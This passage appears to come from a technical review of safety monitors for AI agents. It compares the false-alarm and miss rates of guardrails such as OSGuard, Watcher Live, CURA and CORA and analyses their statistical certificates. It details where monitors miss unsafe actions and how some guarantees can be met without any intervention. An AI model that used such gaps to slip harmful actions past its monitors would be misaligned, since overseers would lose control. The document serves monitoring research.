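Here h is the monitor's numerical description of a confirmed safe run, and h̃ is a nearby description on the boundary between runs that trigger alarms and runs that don't. The model being trained, f, scores how safe each looks. The weight λ is larger when the move from h to h̃ is small and well supported. The method also avoids lowering the scores of alarms that look plausibly safe. It trains several models this way, combines their rankings into one, and adjusts the result using similarities between the alarms.

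With this ranking, about 23 of the first 27 alarms were false, compared with 18 when a small language model judged each alarm afresh. In a larger test on 4,054 alarms, the method found 94 false alarms in the first 5%, against 66 for the best single competing method. But that 5% is about 200 alarms, so dismissing them all unread would have discarded more than 100 genuine warnings. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review, and they leave every original alarm in force.

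### Agents that work through the screen

*OSGuard*, the benchmark that introduced "unsafe completion", also tests how well monitors classify single actions by screen agents. The monitor, which *OSGuard* calls a guardrail, checks each action before it happens. It receives the user's request, a screenshot, a text description of the interface and the proposed action. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated (off-task but harmless) or unsafe, and blocks the last two. Human annotators given the same information labelled 324 actions, 80 as allowed, 116 as unrelated and 128 as unsafe.

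The percentages below are approximate, because most of them are calculated from the benchmark's rounded precision and F1 scores. (F1 combines precision and recall.)

| Guardrail | Allowed actions blocked | Unrelated or unsafe actions let through | Unsafe actions classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 4% | 10% | 69% |
| GPT 5.1 | 14% | 23% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 16% | 48% |
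| DeAction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 22% | 21% |

DeAction's accuracy fell from 84% on its own benchmark to 58% in *OSGuard*'s test, which *OSGuard* presents as evidence that the monitor transfers poorly. Most of that fall seems to come from the switch to three labels. DeAction often classified unsafe actions as unrelated, but it still blocked them. When scored only on whether it blocked or allowed each action, it was about 81% accurate in the same test.

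Only 49 of the actions came from ordinary desktop tasks, and the monitors should have allowed all of them. Gemini blocked none, while the prompted Claude model blocked 13. Gemini's result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6% per action, which would be a serious nuisance over a long run. The test is therefore too small to show that Gemini would rarely interrupt safe work.

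*OSGuard* also ran the Gemini guardrail live on 45 tasks with added hazards. Without it, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, one unsafe run became safe and another stopped early, but one of the 28 safe runs also stopped early. The guardrail interrupted very little, but 15 of the 17 unsafe runs remained unsafe. Changes this small could easily be chance, because an agent may behave differently when it repeats a task. The count of interruptions also includes only runs that ended early, so it omits cases where the guardrail wrongly blocked an action and the agent recovered.

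### Harmless changes that block valid actions

A monitor can also raise a false alarm because something changed after the agent last looked. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with tool-using agents that manage computing infrastructure. In one case, an agent reads that a snapshot of data has passed validation and proposes to promote it for wider use. Before the promotion goes through, another user edits the record. The promotion is still fine if the edit only adds an audit entry, but it should not go ahead if the edit records a failed validation.

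The researchers compared three commit guards, which make a last check when an action writes to the database. They used scripted actions, each with a harmless and a harmful version of the intervening change, and checked the results with a separate program.

| What the guard checks | Valid actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Whether this record has changed | 80% |
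| Whether the conditions for a safe action still hold | 0% |

None of the three let through an unsafe write under the tested conditions. The 80% follows from the test's design, in which four-fifths of the harmless changes touched the record, so it doesn't predict how often such blocks happen in practice. In a simulation with randomly timed edits, the share of attempts that a record-version guard falsely blocked rose from 4.8% to 45.5% as harmless edits became more common.

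The guard that checks conditions protects only against dangers that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five that nobody had, such as an expired approval or a new job that depended on a file marked for deletion. It missed all five, while the two cruder guards caught three. Conditions can also change between a screen agent's screenshot and its click, though these tests did not include a screen agent.

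### Watcher Live

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives the company's own figures for a monitor it sells, aimed mainly at coding agents. The monitor rates each action's severity from 1 to 10 and by default blocks those rated 6 or higher. The company reports that the monitor caught 92.9% of actions with a true severity of 8 to 10 and blocked none of the harmless ones, those with a severity of 1 to 3. A cheaper version caught 88.4% and blocked under 1% of the harmless actions.

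These rates exclude severities 4 to 7, which are the hard cases. The test set contains 1,965 tool calls, with failures that Apollo Research inserted into real sessions. Language models assigned most of the severity labels, after the company checked the method against more than 100 labels from a researcher. The company also chose the models and thresholds by their results on its own evaluations, which tends to make the final figures look better. Its figure for everyday use, where the monitor blocks fewer than one action in 1,000, is probably more informative. That figure includes correct blocks, so the false-alarm rate per action should be even lower, at least on the traffic that Apollo Research measured.

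### Which results are comparable

Two false-alarm rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same alarm unit, on similar work, and with labels that mean roughly the same thing. Few of these results meet that standard.

| Result | Agent | Alarm unit | Safe work flagged | Unsafe work missed | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Coding | Run | 2.3% and 5.0% | None that it could model | Auto Mode on the same benchmark |
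| Auto Mode, tested by Sistla and colleagues | Coding | Run | 1.7% to 35.3% | 1% to 18% | Tether on the same benchmark |
| Auto Mode, tested by Anthropic | Coding | Tool call | 0.4% | 17% (real), 5.7% (synthetic) | Watcher Live's everyday figure, loosely |
| Auto Mode at Gusto | Coding | Session | At most 10% | Unknown | None of the others |
| Three monitors, tested by Yan and colleagues | Tool-using | Alarm | Unknown; 39% to 58% of alarms were false | Unknown | Precision figures only |
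| *OSGuard*, single actions | Screen | Action | 4% to 30% | 10% to 23%, including unrelated actions | DeAction's results on its own benchmark, loosely |
| *OSGuard*, live tasks | Screen | Run | 1 of 28 stopped | 15 of 17 | None of the others |
| Commit guards | Tool-using, scripted | Attempted write after a harmless change | 0% to 100% | None under the tested conditions | One another |
| Watcher Live, test set | Coding | Tool call | 0% to under 1% | 7% to 12% of severe cases | Its own two versions |

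## What does a certified false-alarm rate guarantee?

With a false-alarm budget of 10%, CURA raised a false alarm on 19 of 290 successful runs, or 6.6%. The rate on future runs could be higher, either because those 290 happened to be easy or because someone picked the threshold after seeing which value did well on them.

A certified alarm comes with a proven bound on the future rate, under stated assumptions. The proof concerns a procedure that turns a calibration set (held-out runs with known outcomes) into a threshold, θ̂. The bound is

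P(FPR(θ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where α is the false-alarm budget and FPR(θ) is the probability that a new successful run triggers an alarm at any step when the threshold is θ. The outer probability refers to the calibration set, which could have turned out differently. The confidence parameter δ is the permitted probability that an unlucky calibration set yields a threshold that breaks the budget. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing a threshold that interrupts no more than one successful run in ten.

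### Reading the certificate

If 1,000 operators each collected their own calibration set and followed the same procedure at these settings, about 950 or more should end up with a true false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The others would get a threshold whose true rate exceeds 10%, and they couldn't tell this from their calibration data.

A good threshold can also produce more false alarms than expected by chance. If its true false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, a batch of 100 successful runs will contain 14 or more false alarms about one time in eight.

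The 5% risk applies separately to each new calibration set. An operator who recalibrates every month for a year could have up to a 46% chance of using at least one bad threshold, if the twelve sets are independent. Gao also warns that such a bound does not cover a series of redeployments or several groups of tasks at once.

A score can be "calibrated", meaning that its probabilities are accurate, without providing this guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a verifier rates 99% of runs as having a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% as having a 50% chance, and is right about both groups. An operator willing to accept a 1% false-alarm rate might raise an alarm whenever the estimated chance of success is 1% or less. But the low-rated group is so large that it contains about half of the successful runs, and this rule interrupts all of them.

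### Learn-then-Test

CURA's certificate rests on a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced for prediction models of any kind. The method starts from the assumption that a threshold breaks the budget, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration runs provide enough evidence against that assumption. For an alarm, it works as follows:

1. Freeze the score. The operator fits every part of the monitor on other runs and then changes nothing.
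2. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest, before looking at the calibration runs. The strictest is the highest one, which raises the fewest alarms.
3. Test the first threshold. If k of the n successful calibration runs trigger an alarm, calculate p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k). This is the probability of k or fewer false alarms in n runs if the true rate were exactly α.
4. If p ≤ δ, accept the threshold and test the next one. At the first threshold that does not pass, stop and use the last one that did. If even the strictest does not pass, the operator has no certified threshold.

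Suppose an operator has 100 successful calibration runs and chooses α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

| Threshold | False alarms in 100 runs | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.00003 | Pass |
| 25 | 2 | 0.002 | Pass |
| 20 | 4 | 0.024 | Pass (selected) |
| 15 | 6 | 0.117 | Stop |
| 10 | 9 | – | Not tested |

This test permits at most four false alarms, because five would give p = 0.058. The operator has measured a rate of 4% but can claim only that the true rate is at most 10%. The difference allows for chance, since a threshold with a true rate of 10% would still produce four or fewer false alarms in 2.4% of calibration sets.

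Testing many thresholds would normally increase the chance that a bad one passes by luck. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 50 candidate thresholds, each would need p ≤ 0.001, which permits only one false alarm in 100 runs. The fixed order makes this correction unnecessary, because the operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first one in the list whose true rate exceeds the budget passes its test. The probability of this is at most δ.

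The first step matters because a monitor that has learned normal behaviour from the calibration runs will score those runs as more normal than new ones. It will raise too few alarms on them, so the test will accept a threshold that is too low.

The binomial test is exact because each run either triggers an alarm or does not. Schirmer and colleagues used a more general bound, which also works for errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, their bound would permit three false alarms instead of four.

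### A bound on the average

A looser guarantee is available from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. For false alarms, their rule amounts to choosing the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 successful runs and a 10% budget, it permits nine false alarms, because 10/101 is 9.9% and 11/101 is 10.9%.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next run as a false alarm in advance. The argument relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the new run and the calibration runs would not change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, the new run is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking by risk, so its chance of being among the ten riskiest is 10/101.

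This rule bounds only the average false-alarm rate over possible calibration sets, E[FPR(θ̂)] ≤ α. The table compares the two methods for 100 independent runs, assuming that no scores tie and that the operator uses every permitted false alarm.

| | Learn-then-Test | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms permitted in 100 runs | 4 | 9 |
| Average true false-alarm rate | 5.0% | 9.9% |
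| Calibration sets that lead to a true rate above 10% | 2.4% | 45% |
| True rate that only one calibration set in 20 exceeds | 8.9% | 15% |

Conformal risk control uses almost the whole false-alarm budget on average, but nearly half of the operators who rely on it will exceed theirs. Learn-then-Test keeps almost all operators within budget, but it leaves about half the budget unused, so the monitor catches fewer failures. Schirmer and colleagues found this loss of power in their tests, and they suggest the stricter kind of guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration data. If an alarm only makes the agent reconsider an action, an operator might reasonably accept a bound on the average rate.

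Conformal risk control also requires that lowering the threshold never reduces the error. The number of false alarms meets this condition, because a lower threshold can only add alarms. But the share of alarms that are false (one minus precision) can fall, because the added alarms may be mostly correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the average error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Learn-then-Test has no such requirement, so in principle it could certify precision. "Learn then Test" does something similar for an image classifier that can leave images unlabeled, bounding its error rate on only the images it labels. But a certificate for precision would hold only while failures stayed about as common as in the calibration data.

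### How many safe runs does a certificate need?

The best result any threshold can achieve on the calibration set is zero false alarms. Even then, Learn-then-Test accepts it only if

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

because (1 − α)^n is the probability that n independent safe runs all avoid a false alarm when the true rate is α. With α = δ = 0.05, 58 runs are not quite enough, since 0.95^58 is 5.1%. With 59 runs, the probability falls to 4.8%. Gao derives the same minimum of 59 from the formula n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

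| False-alarm budget | Minimum for Learn-then-Test (δ = 0.05) | Minimum for conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 4 |
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |

Gao could not set any threshold on ST-WebAgentBench because a 10% false-alarm budget requires at least 29 independent safe calibration cases, and he had only 23.

The minimum number of runs is enough for a certificate but probably not for a useful alarm. With 59 runs and a 5% budget, no run is allowed to trigger an alarm, so one very odd successful run can set the threshold so high that most failures don't reach it. More runs let the operator use more of the budget. At α = 0.10, the share of runs allowed to trigger a false alarm is 4% with 100 runs, 6.9% with 290 and about 8.4% with 1,000.

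The runs also have to be independent. Suppose an operator repeats one task 59 times and the agent does the same thing each time. The runs are exchangeable, since shuffling identical runs changes nothing, but together they contain no more information than one run. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 20% across all tasks would have an 80% chance of passing. Gao therefore notes that exchangeability alone is not enough for the high-probability bound.

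CURA's calibration needs no examples of failure, but someone still has to establish which runs succeeded. The agent's own claims of success would be too unreliable, since 64 of the 331 in the CURA study were false. The false-alarm bound would probably still hold if those failed runs were included in the calibration. Failed runs tend to score higher, so they would push the threshold up, and the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer failures.

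### A threshold on each run's maximum

E-valuator reaches its threshold more directly. An alarm goes off at some step exactly when the highest score in the run exceeds the threshold, so Sadhuka and colleagues record one number for each successful calibration run, its maximum. They sort these numbers from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position

k = min{j : P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ j) ≤ δ}

With 100 runs, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th-lowest maximum score. Four runs have a higher maximum, so the method allows four false alarms, the same number as Learn-then-Test, but doesn't need a list of candidate thresholds. Using each run's maximum also accounts for differences in run length.

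Sadhuka and colleagues then use this to bound the average false-alarm rate. The calibration set may by chance yield a bad threshold, with probability at most δ. Even a good threshold can raise a false alarm, with probability at most α, so the average rate is at most α + δ. To keep the total within 10%, they use α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01.

With 100 successful runs, those settings permit only two false alarms, whereas conformal risk control permits nine under the same average budget. The stricter limit allows e-valuator to provide the high-probability bound as well, but an operator who needs only the average bound loses a good deal of recall. The stricter limit is probably one reason why e-valuator's realised false-alarm rate on HotpotQA was 31% when the budget was 40%.

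### Ville's inequality and estimated ratios

Some alarms can do without a calibrated threshold. One kind uses an e-process, the record of a gambler's money from the earlier discussion of e-valuator. If M_t is her money after step t, Ville's inequality (1939) states that

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at some step | the run succeeds) ≤ α

For a 10% budget, the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches ten dollars. Suppose she quits as soon as she has ten dollars, and let p be the probability that she reaches that amount. On average, she cannot finish with more than the dollar she started with, so 10p ≤ 1 and p is at most 10%.

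The bound is "anytime-valid", meaning it holds over all steps together, however long the run lasts and whenever the operator stops watching. It has no δ because it does not depend on a calibration set.

The argument requires fair odds. The true ratio of failure likelihood to success likelihood gives fair odds, but e-valuator has to estimate that ratio. Suppose estimation errors give the gambler an average profit of 5% per step on successful runs. Over 20 steps, her expected money grows from $1 to 1.05^20, or about $2.65. The same argument then guarantees only that she reaches $10 in at most 26.5% of successful runs.

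This has happened in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a version of Ville's rule that also lowers the threshold by a random amount at the final step to catch more failures. It exceeded its false-alarm budget on four of their six datasets. The excess was sometimes small. On HotpotQA, for example, the false-alarm rate was 41% with a 40% budget. Schirmer and colleagues found that the anytime-valid version of e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% budgets on Mistral's mathematics solutions.

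A threshold set on calibration runs avoids the problem, because it depends only on how often the estimated ratio reaches that level on real successful runs. A poor estimate then lowers recall but does not weaken the false-alarm bound.

The e-process version of CURA that Kumar and colleagues tried had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% at the 10% budget. This is compatible with the bound but does not confirm it, since the rate was measured on 290 successful runs and the true rate could easily be 12%. The bound also requires the bets to be fair given everything that happened earlier in the run, which is doubtful when, for instance, a slow machine makes every step look unusual.

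### CURA's certified results

The main version of CURA uses Learn-then-Test with δ = 0.05. Kumar and colleagues report two sets of results. In the first, they chose each threshold and measured its false-alarm rate on the same successful runs. In the second, they split the 290 successful runs into separate sets for fitting the monitor, choosing the threshold and testing the alarm, and repeated this split 200 times.

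| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same runs** | | | |
| False-alarm rate | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.9% |
| Recall | 28.2% | 42.3% | 60.6% |
| Median lead time (steps) | 42 | 31 | 19 |
| **Three-way splits** | | | |
| Average false-alarm rate | 1.9% | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Average recall | 24% | 41% | 56% |
| Splits with a test rate above α | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.5% |

Every average false-alarm rate is well below its budget, as expected with the binomial test. If the three sets were about equal in size, each held about 97 runs. The test would then allow four false alarms at the 10% budget, giving an average true rate of 5.1%, close to the observed 5.6%. The lower recall in the three-way splits may therefore come partly from smaller calibration sets, which require a stricter threshold.

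At the 20% budget, 6.5% of the splits exceeded the limit, slightly more than the permitted 5%. The certificate may still hold, because it applies to the true false-alarm rate, and the rate measured on a small test set can be higher by chance. The 200 splits also reuse the same 290 runs, so they provide much less information than 200 independent trials.

The bound applies to successful runs as a whole, not to each kind of task. At the 10% budget, CURA's false-alarm rate was 10.8% (7 of 65) on tasks spanning several applications, while it raised no false alarms on 41 successful image-editing and operating-system tasks. These samples are small, but a user who mostly works across applications could see a rate above 10% even if the certificate is valid.

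### Is CURA better than counting?

Kumar and colleagues used the same method to calibrate the two simpler alarms, based on token count and step count. The table shows how many of the 71 failures each alarm caught, with the number of false alarms among the 290 successes in brackets. For all three alarms, they chose the threshold and measured its performance on the same runs.

| Budget | CURA | Token count | Step count |
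|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 (7) | 19 (8) | 13 (8) |
| 10% | 30 (19) | 24 (20) | 24 (20) |
| 20% | 43 (46) | 27 (46) | 33 (42) |

The main text instead compares CURA's recall from the three-way splits with the simpler alarms' recall from this table. At the 10% budget, CURA's recall is 0.41 and the token-count alarm's is 0.34, a difference of about five failures out of 71. Even if CURA had caught every failure that the token-count alarm caught, plus five more, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06, so the result is only weak evidence in CURA's favour.

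CURA's advantage is more convincing at the 20% budget, where it caught 16 more failures than the token-count alarm with the same number of false alarms. It also caught ten more failures than the step-count alarm, but raised four more false alarms. At the 5% budget, an operator would gain little from using CURA instead of the token-count alarm, which is much simpler to build and explain.

### Which runs set the threshold?

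Kumar and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how they obtained their headline result of 42.3% recall at a 6.6% false-alarm rate. In the main text, they fit the monitor and choose the threshold on separate sets of successful runs, as Learn-then-Test requires. According to the limitations section, some results use models fitted on all 290 successful runs, while the threshold calibration stays separate. But fitting on all 290 would leave no successful runs for calibration.

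The headline false-alarm rates come from the same successful runs used to set the thresholds, according to section G.3 of the supplement. The breakdown by application lists 290 such runs.

The counts support this. With 290 calibration runs, the binomial test permits at most 8, 20 and 46 false alarms at the three budgets. The token-count alarm had exactly those numbers, and CURA had 7, 19 and 46. This would be a strange coincidence if the calibration set had been smaller. With 145 runs, for example, the test would permit a rate of only 5.5% at the 10% budget, but CURA's rate was 6.6%.

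Measuring the false-alarm rate on the calibration runs does little harm by itself. If the score was fixed beforehand, the certificate still holds, and 19 false alarms in 290 runs would imply an average true rate of about 6.9% instead of 6.6%. It would be more serious if the researchers also fitted CURA's models of normal behaviour on those runs. The proof would then not apply to the published thresholds, including the 16.97 used at the 10% budget, and the true false-alarm rate could be higher than the measured one.

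The three-way splits are cleaner evidence because each used different runs for fitting, calibration and testing. Any distortion appears to be small, since the average false-alarm rate stayed at 5.6% and recall fell by only about one percentage point at the 10% budget. However, these results support the procedure, not the particular threshold of 16.97. An operator who wants a certificate for a deployed alarm should fit the monitor on one set of runs, choose the threshold on another and then change neither.

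### An alarm that never fires

An alarm that never fires has a false-alarm rate of zero, so it satisfies the certificate for every α and δ, but it also catches nothing. When E-valuator has too few calibration runs, it sets the threshold to infinity, so its alarm never fires.

An alarm that flags runs at random can also have a certified false-alarm rate. If it flags 5% of runs, it will interrupt 5% of the successful ones and catch 5% of the failures. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) makes the same point about sets of predicted labels. The guarantee for these sets holds even if the scores are pure noise, but the sets are then useless.

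A false-alarm certificate doesn't guarantee any minimum recall, so it needs to be reported with the recall measured at the same threshold. CURA's recall of 42.3% is clearly better than that of random flagging, which would catch only about 6.6% of failures at CURA's headline false-alarm rate. But the 42.3% is an estimate from 71 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 54%.

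## Can missed unsafe actions be certified too?

The mathematics behind a false-alarm certificate can also limit misses, if the operator calibrates on unsafe runs instead of safe ones and counts misses instead of false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues define the miss rate at threshold θ as

R(θ) = P(no alarm at any step | the run is unsafe)

A higher threshold now increases the error, so the operator chooses the highest threshold that still meets the miss budget, ε. For a bound on the average, the condition is

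(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where m is the number of the n unsafe calibration runs that trigger no alarm. With 100 unsafe runs and a 5% budget, the monitor may miss four. The minimum sample sizes for a 5% budget also carry over, at 19 unsafe runs for the average bound and 59 for the high-confidence one.

### Finding enough unsafe runs

Safe runs accumulate through ordinary use, but unsafe ones are rare. If 0.5% of runs are unsafe, an operator would have to label about 3,800 runs to find 19 unsafe ones, and about 11,800 to find 59. Labelling only the runs that the monitor rates as suspicious would take less work, but it would make the measured miss rate too low, because the calibration set would contain too many of the unsafe runs that the monitor detects.

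The alternative is to produce unsafe runs on purpose, as Ning and colleagues did when they staged accidents from 13 templates. A certificate based on those accidents would cover real accidents only if they resembled the staged ones and occurred in similar proportions. Safe calibration runs have to be representative too, but an operator can collect them from the agent's actual work.

### What a low miss rate costs

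Schirmer and colleagues tested guarantees on the miss rate using their mathematics data, counting wrong answers as unsafe. They used two calibration methods, one that bounds the average miss rate and one that bounds the miss rate with high confidence. Both kept misses within the set limit. They left out e-valuator because it can bound only false alarms.

Low miss rates came with high false-alarm rates, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions that are flagged, so it can't be directly explained by Schirmer and colleagues' observation that Claude produces more correct solutions than Mistral-7B. Claude's errors may look more like its correct work than Mistral-7B's do. They are also rarer, which makes the calibration set smaller and requires a more cautious threshold.

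Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, calibrated 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. At a 5% miss budget, every judge had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to, because Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left only 17 or 18 attacks, and a 5% budget requires at least 19.

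The results are more informative for a 10% budget, where a judge built on Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. There were so few attacks that the rule allowed no misses in the calibration half, so a single low-scoring attack could lower the threshold a lot.

More data would help, but only to a limited extent. Ray shows that no decision rule can achieve a better trade-off between misses and false alarms than the judge's information allows. Calibration only selects a point on that trade-off.

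Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe runs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the unsafe average is higher by d. To miss only 5% of unsafe runs, the threshold has to be 1.645 below the unsafe average. The false-alarm rate then depends on d:

| d | AUROC | False-alarm rate at a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 5% |

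A false-alarm certificate sets a minimum for the threshold, and a miss certificate sets a maximum. With d = 1 and both error rates limited to 5%, the minimum is 1.645 and the maximum is −0.645, so no threshold satisfies both. A threshold can satisfy both only when d is at least about 3.3.

Whether or not its scores follow bell curves, a monitor that keeps both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate within 5% must have an AUROC of at least 0.90, because its recall is at least 95% at every false-alarm rate from 5% to 100%. Ray's judges had AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.86, and CURA's score for finished runs reached 0.828, so more calibration data could not have brought any of them within both limits.

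### How CORA withholds risky actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a certified monitor for phone agents that checks each proposed tap, swipe or text entry before the phone carries it out. CORA is unrelated to the similarly named CURA.

The Guardian is a model that gives each proposed action a risk score s between 0 and 1, based on the user's request, the current screen, the recent history and the action itself. Because it scores a specific action, it can distinguish "Cancel" from "Confirm transfer" on the same screen. It keeps the user's original request fixed and treats text on the screen as untrusted evidence, which helps it resist instructions planted there. Feng and colleagues built the Guardian from a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it on 1,588 labelled actions, about half of them harmful.

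CORA executes the action if s ≤ τ̂. Otherwise it withholds the action, and a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user or make the agent reconsider.

The threshold τ̂ comes from conformal risk control, the method behind the average false-alarm bound. For each labelled calibration action i, let

L_i(τ) = 1 if the action is harmful and s_i ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

CORA chooses the largest τ for which

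(L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b

where b is the harm budget. With 1,075 calibration actions and a budget of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful ones.

### What the harm budget limits

The calibration set contains harmless actions as well as harmful ones, and n counts them all. The guarantee is therefore

P(an action is harmful and CORA executes it) ≤ b

This probability equals q × (miss rate), where q is the share of proposed actions that are harmful. If q is 0.5%, an operator can meet a 1% budget by executing everything and never intervening. The table shows the highest miss rate that a 1% budget permits:

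| Share of proposed actions that are harmful | Highest permitted miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |

The operator could choose a smaller budget, but b would have to be 0.05% to limit the miss rate to 10% when 0.5% of actions are harmful. The formula then requires at least 1,999 labelled actions, about ten of which would be harmful. Calibrating directly on harmful actions requires nine, so CORA's formula does not avoid the need for unsafe examples.

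Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of "autonomous actions", meaning the ones CORA executes. But the formula divides by all proposed actions. If CORA executed only a fifth of them, a 1% harm rate under the formula would mean that 5% of executed actions were harmful.

The risk also accumulates over long runs. At 1% per action, CORA executes an average of 0.3 harmful actions in a run of 30. If harm were independent from one action to the next, 26% of such runs would contain at least one. Limiting the average to 0.01 per run would require a budget of 0.033% per action and at least 2,999 labelled actions.

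### Are steps from one run exchangeable?

CORA's proof requires the next action to be exchangeable with the calibration actions. Steps from the same run usually aren't, because they share a task, an app and any earlier mistakes. Their order also matters, since an agent tends to open apps early in a run and press "Send" late. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which describes a system for deciding when a small model should hand over a step to a larger one, neither checks nor assumes that steps are exchangeable, so it makes no conformal guarantee.

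Dependence between actions in the same run can break the bound. Suppose each run has 50 actions, and that all of them are harmful in one run in 20 and none are in the other runs. Overall, 5% of actions are harmful. An operator calibrates on 1,000 actions from 20 runs with a budget of 1%, using a Guardian that gives every action the same score.

There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 runs is bad. In that case, the operator sees no harm in 1,000 actions and lets the agent execute everything, and 5% of future actions cause harm. If the sample contains a bad run, the rule withholds everything and the harm rate is zero. The average harm rate is therefore 0.36 × 5%, or 1.8%, nearly twice the budget.

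Feng and colleagues never split a run, or runs from the same task template, between calibration and test data. This keeps near-copies of calibration steps out of the test data. But the formula still treats 1,075 actions as 1,075 exchangeable cases, although they come from far fewer runs.

A better solution is to calibrate on whole runs. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) assumes only that complete runs are exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. Its bound covers runs that contain a failure but that the system accepts. An operator can also meet this bound without intervening if failures are rare enough.

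Ray offers one certificate of each kind. The first is calibrated on harmful actions and divides the budget by the number of steps, so a 5% budget over 30 steps allows a miss rate of only 0.17% and requires at least 599 labelled violations. The second needs only 19 whole runs, but it counts harmless runs too.

| Certificate | Calibration cases | What it limits | Can an operator meet it without intervening when harm is rare? |
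|---|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues | Unsafe runs | Share of unsafe runs missed | No |
| Ray, by action | Harmful actions | Share of harmful actions missed | No |
| Ray, by run | All runs | Share of runs in which a violation gets through | Yes |
| Opoku and Banahene | All runs | Share of runs that fail and that the system accepts | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | All actions | Share of actions that are harmful and executed | Yes |

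None of these certificates limits how often the system interrupts the user. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) likewise warns that its bound covers the chance of an error at any step but not the share of runs that go to a human.

### CORA's test results

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 1,075 held-out actions with a harm budget of 5%, which gave a threshold of 0.952. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

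| At a threshold of 0.952 | Actions executed | Harmful actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian's threshold alone | 967 | 26 (2.42%) |
| Test of the Diagnostician | 1,003 | 61 (5.67%) |
| Simple rules in place of the Diagnostician | 1,038 | 95 (8.84%) |

The threshold alone stayed well within the budget, but the test of the Diagnostician exceeded it. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it probably arose because the Diagnostician released some of the actions that the Guardian had withheld. If all three tests used the same actions, the Diagnostician released 36, of which 35 were harmful. The certificate does not cover such releases, because its proof assumes that withheld actions never go ahead.

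These counts also show that a harm rate can be much lower than a miss rate. A harm rate of 5.67% seems low only because most proposed actions were harmless. The test set must have contained between 95 and 132 harmful actions, so the threshold alone missed between 20% and 27% of them, and the version with the Diagnostician missed between 46% and 64%.

The researchers also created Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. The harmful tasks are split equally among malicious requests, planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes. People wrote them independently of the calibration data, so the certificate does not apply to them.

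The table compares CORA with AutoGLM, the phone agent it monitored. It includes two other benchmarks, MobileRisk for detecting unsafe behaviour and AndroidWorld for completing ordinary tasks. The MobileRisk counts are again reconstructed from percentages.

| | AutoGLM alone | With CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-Harm, harmful tasks: harmful actions executed, as a share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
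| The same, as a share of executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% |
| MobileRisk: unsafe cases flagged | 45 of 102 | 78 of 102 |
| MobileRisk: safe cases flagged | 27 of 102 | 55 of 102 |
| AndroidWorld: tasks completed | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

On Phone-Harm, harmful executions were slightly more common with CORA than without it, but they made up a smaller share of executed steps, apparently because the agent executed more steps overall. These figures need checking. Harm can't be a smaller share of executed steps than of all steps, but Feng and colleagues report that it is for three of the eight methods they compared.

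CORA also emphasises its "Goal Achievement Rate" of 79.8% on the harmful tasks, against 44.4% for AutoGLM alone. According to its appendix, this rate is the share of steps executed, so it doesn't measure task completion. AndroidWorld does measure completion, but the gain there is two tasks out of 20, which could easily be chance.

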